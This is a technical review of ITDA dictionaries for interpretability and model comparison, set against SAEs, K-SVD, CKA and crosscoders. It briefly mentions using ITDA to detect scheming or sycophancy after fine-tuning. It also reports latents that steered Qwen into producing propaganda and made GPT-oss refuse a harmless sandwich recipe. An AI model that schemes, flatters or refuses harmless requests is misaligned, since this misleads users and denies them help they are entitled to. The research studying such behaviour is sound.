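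The interpretability test used dictionaries of 64,000 vectors with an $L_0$ of 64. Gemini 2.0 Flash received images in which blue highlighting showed where an atom was active, and described what the highlighted areas had in common. It then judged whether other images fit the description. ITDA atoms and SAE latents scored similarly, and both generally scored better than single neurons.

When Shabalin and colleagues looked at the images, they found that ITDA atoms tended to represent colors, textures and regions of the image, while SAE latents more often picked out objects such as hats and faces. ITDA atoms were also active on fewer patches, so they covered those areas less completely. The scores did not reflect the difference in what the atoms and latents represented. "Blue areas" is an accurate description and easy to check, so an atom for blue can score as highly as one for faces, even though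 it is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model represents a face.

Nobody has established why ITDA reconstructed activations better than SAEs on FLUX.1 but clearly worse on Gemma. The FLUX.1 SAEs may have been a weaker baseline, since they were trained on much less data than the language-model SAEs and up to 30% of their latents were dead, meaning they almost never activated. Shabalin and colleagues also used gradient pursuit and standardized activations, which could have affected the result.

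The data may also have helped, because most of the variance in FLUX.1's residual stream lies in a few dozen directions and neighboring patches have similar activations, so a stored example may closely match many others. Shabalin and colleagues also used a different measure, the share of variance explained, whereas the cross-entropy loss score depends on how well the model predicts when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. ITDA could do well on the first and badly on the second if it loses small components that matter for prediction. All of this is conjecture, and repeating the Gemma test with gradient pursuit and standardized activations would be a useful first check.

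### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

ITDA replaces both the encoder and the learned dictionary of an SAE. Other methods change only one of these, so comparing ITDA with them helps show where its losses come from.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* describes SAEs that keep a learned dictionary but use matching pursuit as the encoder. On four vision models, they explained more variance than ordinary SAEs at comparable sparsity. They have also reconstructed activations better than ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, where ITDA reconstructed them badly, so matching pursuit is unlikely to be the cause.

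Despite their better reconstruction, the matching pursuit SAEs did worse than ordinary SAEs on Gemma at sparse probing with 1 or 16 latents. A flexible encoder can find combinations of latents that fit an activation closely but don't match any concept a person would name.

Matching pursuit does suit ITDA in one respect, since a one-pass encoder would probably handle ITDA's heavily overlapping atoms poorly. The atoms must overlap a lot because they are whole activations and some come from neighboring tokens. Experiments on handwritten digits in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* suggest that one-pass encoders favor dictionaries whose vectors are nearly perpendicular. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder learned dictionaries with more overlap, but the vectors they chose for any one image overlapped less.

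Even with a good search, overlap makes a code harder to trust. Let $\mu$ be the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two different atoms. A classical result guarantees that an exact sparse code is unique, and that orthogonal matching pursuit can find it, if the number of atoms in it, $k$, satisfies

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

The two atoms in the earlier worked example have a dot product of 0.6, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the best possible value of $\mu$ for a large dictionary is about 1/48, which extends the guarantee to codes of up to 24 atoms. ITDA's atoms will be much further from perpendicular, and its codes for Llama use up to 40. Codes too large for the guarantee can still be correct, but a different set of atoms might reconstruct the activation equally well.

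The closest comparison with ITDA is *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the classical K-SVD algorithm to millions of activations with thousands of dimensions. Like ITDA, DB-KSVD finds codes by matching pursuit, but after each round it also adjusts every dictionary vector to better fit the activations that use it. On Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 160M, it was competitive with SAEs on six SAEBench measures.

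This makes ITDA's fixed dictionary the most likely reason for its poor results on Gemma. It also weakens the case for accepting those results in exchange for speed. According to Stanford AI Lab, the new version of K-SVD finds interpretable features for language models in 8 minutes, while a simple implementation would take over 30 days. The ITDAs for GPT-2 small also took 8 minutes on average. The models and hardware differ, so the times aren't directly comparable, but learning a dictionary evidently doesn't have to take hours. However, K-SVD's atoms lack the labels that ITDA's have, because an adjusted vector is no longer the activation of any particular token.

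*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that the dictionary is the limiting factor. It used artificial activations made from known directions to check whether each method recovered those directions. Given the true directions, a step-by-step solver found the right codes almost perfectly. Given an SAE's dictionary, it did not do meaningfully better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned directions were wrong.

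They also tested real activations from Gemma 2 2B on eight text-classification tasks. Classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy using codes from a classically learned dictionary, 94.6% using codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% using the raw activations. These differences are small. A method that only matches the raw activations doesn't make concepts easier to detect, though it would still be useful if its parts were easier to understand.

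### What random dictionaries can achieve

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs whose dictionaries involve little or no learning often do not do badly on the standard tests, as they should if learning the dictionary matters so much. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens for each. In one version, they fixed the dictionary at random directions and trained only the rest of the SAE. In another, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above.

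The second version came close to ordinary SAEs. In one comparison it explained 79% of the variance, against 85% for full training, and in another it scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, against 0.90. It did as well as the ordinary SAE or better in a test of whether changing latents can edit one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

But this version still leaves plenty of room to learn. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully fixed dictionary is the stricter test. It explained only 58% of the variance and did clearly worse at editing facts, but in one comparison of sparse probing with a single latent, it and the trained SAE both scored 0.70. With tens of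 thousands of latents to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment of SAEs. They suggest, but do not claim to have confirmed, that when the directions stay close to random, the encoder mostly selects useful vectors from a large and varied set. ITDA is designed to work this way, and its atoms have an advantage over random directions because they come from regions of the space that the model uses.

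ITDA's comparable interpretability scores are therefore weak evidence that its atoms match features the model uses. They also don't show how much the error threshold contributes. A simple control would be to store the same number of activations chosen at random from the same text, decompose new activations with the same matching pursuit, and compare the scores. If the random dictionary did equally well, selecting activations by their error would add little to reconstruction or interpretability, and one could build the dictionary without computing any sparse codes.

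## Comparing models by the contents of their dictionaries

A model's activations determine which tokens enter its ITDA dictionary. Leask and colleagues therefore compare two models by building a dictionary for each from the same text and counting the tokens that appear in both. Random dictionaries would be useless for this comparison because their contents would depend on chance, not on the models.

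### Rotated activations and shared anchors

Two copies of a model can hold the same information in rotated coordinates, so comparing their activations number by number doesn't show that the information is the same. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They trained the same small network several times to compress images of handwritten digits into two numbers each. Each run placed the digits differently, but the distances between them stayed roughly the same, as if someone had rotated or flipped the whole picture.

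Their solution is to describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors. If $e_x$ is a model's activation for input $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the relative representation of $x$ is

$$r(x) = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \dots,\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_k})\big)$$

Rotating, reflecting or rescaling two vectors together doesn't change the cosine of the angle between them. With 300 anchors, any model gives 300 cosines per input, however wide its activations are, and the twelfth is always the cosine with the twelfth anchor. Adding a constant vector to every activation changes the cosines, so the method works best on activations centered around zero.

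It also assumes that retraining a model preserves the angles between its activations, which is only roughly true. Moschella and colleagues tested this on two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 words and 300 random anchors. In the original coordinates, a word's ten nearest neighbors in the two sets had essentially no overlap. With relative representations, about five of the ten matched on average.

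### From anchors to dictionaries

ITDA also uses shared inputs as reference points, but it compares which ones each model's dictionary contains. Two atoms count as the same if they have the same label. For dictionaries $D_0$ and $D_1$, the measure is the Jaccard similarity:

$$S = \frac{|D_0 \cap D_1|}{|D_0 \cup D_1|}$$

If two dictionaries have five atoms each and share three, together they contain seven different atoms, and the score is 3/7, or about 0.43.

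Rotation doesn't affect this measure either. Matching pursuit uses only dot products, which don't change when all the activations are rotated, so at each step it would choose the same atoms with the same coefficients and leave the same error. Two models that differ only by a rotation would therefore store the same tokens and score 1, provided that both builds start from the same tokens and process the text in the same order.

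### Matching layers between GPT-2 models

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a test for such measures. It uses two models with the same architecture but different random starts. Layer 5 of one should resemble layer 5 of the other more than it resembles layer 4 or 6. The test matches each layer of the first model to the layer of the second that the measure scores as most similar. The measure's accuracy is the share of layers matched correctly.

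Kornblith and colleagues also introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) as a similarity measure for neural networks. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column centered on zero. Linear CKA is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is equivalent to taking the dot product of every pair of inputs within each model and checking how well the two resulting tables agree. CKA ignores rotation and overall scale.

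SVCCA, an older measure from Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), keeps the directions in each layer that account for most of the variance, pairs directions across the two layers so that their values correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Linear regression, the baseline, measures how much of one layer's variance a linear map from the other can predict.

Leask and colleagues ran the test on five instances of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium:

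| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| ITDA | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Relative representations | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Linear CKA | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SVCCA | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Linear regression | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Random guessing would score about 0.08 on the small model, which has 12 layers, and 0.04 on the medium one, which has 24.

On GPT-2 small, ITDA leads relative representations by only 0.01. Five models make 20 ordered pairs, and each pair has 12 picks, one per layer. The lead therefore amounts to two or three picks out of 240 and could easily be chance. On GPT-2 medium the lead is 0.11, or about 50 picks out of 480, which is harder to attribute to chance.

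It isn't entirely clear which version of relative representations ITDA beat. At one point Leask and colleagues describe relative representations as assigning each activation to its nearest anchor. That would discard most of the similarities in $r(x)$, and a version that kept them all might do better.

Massive activations, discussed earlier, may explain CKA's low score. They can put most of a layer's variance along one direction, and linear CKA gives the most weight to high-variance directions. If the same few tokens have massive activations in every middle layer, linear CKA will rate all those layers as similar. Leask and colleagues do not mention removing such tokens, and doing so might narrow ITDA's lead. CKA also needs no learned map between the two models, although they suggest that measures such as CKA generally do. The formula above is the whole calculation, so ITDA has no computational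 advantage here.

### Whole models and training checkpoints

To compare whole models, Leask and colleagues combined the dictionaries from all of a model's layers into one set. Two instances of the same architecture scored between 0.56 and 0.59, while a GPT-2 small and a GPT-2 medium scored 0.46 or 0.47. These scores are lower than the fraction of atoms the dictionaries share. Two dictionaries of the same size with a score of $S$ share $2S/(1+S)$ of their atoms, which is 72% to 74% for two instances of the same architecture and 63% to 64% for a GPT-2 small and a GPT-2 medium.

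Leask and colleagues did not run CKA on whole models because joining the activations from all layers of GPT-2 medium gives 24,576 numbers per token, which they considered impractical. But the dot product of two joined vectors is the sum of the dot products at each layer, so linear CKA would be practical on a reasonable sample of tokens. Running it would show whether ITDA adds anything beyond CKA for comparing whole models.

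They also used ITDA to follow models through training. For Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, they built a dictionary every 10,000 training steps for every layer except the last, and compared each dictionary with the one from the final checkpoint. The first two layers reached a similarity of 1 during the last third of training. No other layer settled, and at the second-to-last checkpoint, later layers had lower similarity.

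This agrees with earlier work. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to show that early layers settle first in image classifiers, and a 2024 study using CKA found the same in Pythia. The experiment also suits ITDA well because it requires hundreds of dictionaries.

Two dictionaries score 1 only if they contain exactly the same tokens. Once one dictionary stores a token that the other leaves out, that difference can also change which later tokens each one stores. The later layers were probably still changing, but their scores may exaggerate how much.

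### When size looks like difference

The Jaccard score depends on the sizes of the dictionaries as well as their contents. A dictionary of 1,000 atoms and one of 2,000 cannot score above 0.5, even if the larger one contains every atom in the smaller one.

A difference in dictionary size could explain the whole gap between GPT-2 small and medium. Suppose the dictionaries of any two of these models share 73% of the smaller one's atoms. If the dictionaries are the same size, the score is $0.73/(2 - 0.73) \approx 0.57$, the same as for two models of one architecture. If one is 30% larger, the score is $0.73/(2.3 - 0.73) \approx 0.46$, the same as for models of different architectures. A 30% difference is plausible, since GPT-2 medium has twice as many layers contributing atoms. Leask and colleagues do not report the dictionary sizes, so the result doesn't establish that the two architectures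 represent text differently.

Activation scale can have a similar effect, because a fixed error threshold is stricter for longer activations. If two models are identical except that one has activations twice as long, that model will usually get a larger dictionary, and the score will fall below 1. Activation lengths can differ much more than this between model families. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) found that typical activation lengths spanned three orders of magnitude across four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters.

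Activation scale may even have helped ITDA in the layer-matching test. Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer with depth, as each layer adds to what is already there. With a fixed threshold, dictionary size could then vary with depth in much the same way in every instance, and layers at the same depth would score higher partly because their dictionaries are similar in size. These matches would be correct, but they would reflect activation length as well as what the layers represent.

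One could reduce these problems by dividing each activation by its length and adjusting each model's threshold until the dictionaries are equally large. Cropping the larger dictionary to its earliest atoms would be a worse solution. Almost every activation is added to the dictionary at first, so two dictionaries built from the same text will share many early atoms even if the models are very different.

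For the same reason, it is hard to know what counts as a low score. Two random samples that each contain 2% of the text would score about 0.01, but two ITDA dictionaries would probably score higher even if the models had nothing in common. Comparing a trained GPT-2 with one that has random weights would give a useful baseline, but Leask and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Models with different tokenizers

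These tests only compared models that split text into the same tokens, but models from different developers usually split it differently. If one model represents "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the label "1989" has no counterpart in the second model. Counting only exact matches would then make the models look more different than they are.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) solved this problem for crosscoders. Its procedure goes through both token sequences together. When two tokens differ, it extends the one with the shorter text until both sides cover the same characters. It then takes the activation at the last token on each side, where both models have processed the same text. On 1,000 samples, this aligned more than 99% for each of two pairs of models. This alignment should also work for ITDA if one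 builds both dictionaries only from aligned positions, but apparently nobody has tried it.

### Finding what changed between two models

A similarity score shows how much two models differ but not in what way. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) criticize CKA and related measures for not identifying the features that two models share. With ITDA, a researcher can learn a little more by reading the list of atoms that only one dictionary contains.

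Leask and colleagues therefore suggest using ITDA for model diffing, or finding what changed inside a model between two versions. For example, they suggest checking whether fine-tuning a model for chat has made it more prone to scheming or sycophancy. They leave this to future work, and no published study seems to have tried it. Shabalin and colleagues applied ITDA to FLUX.1 but did not use it to compare models.

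Most recent work on model diffing uses crosscoders, the SAE variant that learns one set of latents for several models. SharedSAE is a related design that gives each model its own encoder and decoder around a common dictionary. Both need more training than ITDA:

| | ITDA (Leask and colleagues) | Crosscoder (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | SharedSAE (Ognev and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 to 1.2 million tokens per dictionary on Pythia, Gemma and Llama | 100 million aligned pairs of activations | 3.9 million aligned positions |
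| Time | About 8 minutes per dictionary on GPT-2 small | About 24 hours on three H100 GPUs to collect activations, then 24 hours on one to train | About 4 hours on one GPU to train |
| To add a model | Build its dictionaries | Train a new crosscoder | Train an encoder and decoder, in under an hour for a held-out model |

Crosscoders have revealed differences in how models behave. In an ordinary crosscoder, every latent can help rebuild both models' activations, so training favors latents that the models share. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the latents for each model alone. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, one of the latents reserved for Qwen concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened this latent and gave a more truthful answer when they reversed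 it.

Researchers unexpectedly found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-oss 20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Nobody has yet linked atoms found in only one ITDA dictionary to any difference in behavior.

Crosscoders also produce many false leads. Most of the latents that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior, and a latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two of three runs with different random seeds. Training is only part of the cost, since labeling the latents took about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment.

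Crosscoders also ran into difficulties in early attempts to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, the use Leask and colleagues have in mind for ITDA. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) presents a version for narrow fine-tuning that reserves some latents for the differences between the two models' activations. In tests on ten models fine-tuned to have a known quirk, it found a relevant latent for all ten. An earlier design that reserved latents for shared features did so for six, and standard crosscoders for four or five.

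SharedSAE is better suited to finding what models have in common. Ognev and colleagues trained it on models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It explained 80% of the variance in the models' activations on average, compared with 83% for SAEs trained separately on each model. A researcher can describe a latent once and often reuse the description for the other models, including one added later. When Ognev and colleagues added the chat version of their Llama model, SharedSAE did as well on it as the chat model's own SAE.

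Their results also show that a small sample can make a latent seem specific to one model. They looked for latents that only one model used often in a sample of 20,000 tokens. When they increased the sample to 100,000 tokens, 22% of those latents still qualified. Another 36% were also common in other models, and the remaining 42% were too rare to count as common in any model.

ITDA would probably have a similar problem. Two GPT-2 models that differ only in their random initialization share at most about three quarters of their atoms, so a long list of differences may not mean much. A fine-tuned model should be closer to its original, but nobody has measured how close. An atom's absence from a dictionary also doesn't show that the model lacks what the atom represents, because the dictionary may already hold a near-duplicate, perhaps from the next token in the same sentence.

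Giving both models the same atoms might work better. A researcher could choose one list of tokens, collect each model's activations for them, and use these as two matching dictionaries. The researcher could then decompose the same new text with both and look for places where the coefficients differ. Two models that differ only by a rotation would get identical codes, and differences in dictionary size would no longer affect the comparison. The comparison would still be sensitive to small changes that lead matching pursuit to pick a different atom, so a first test should use a fine-tuned model whose new behavior is already known.
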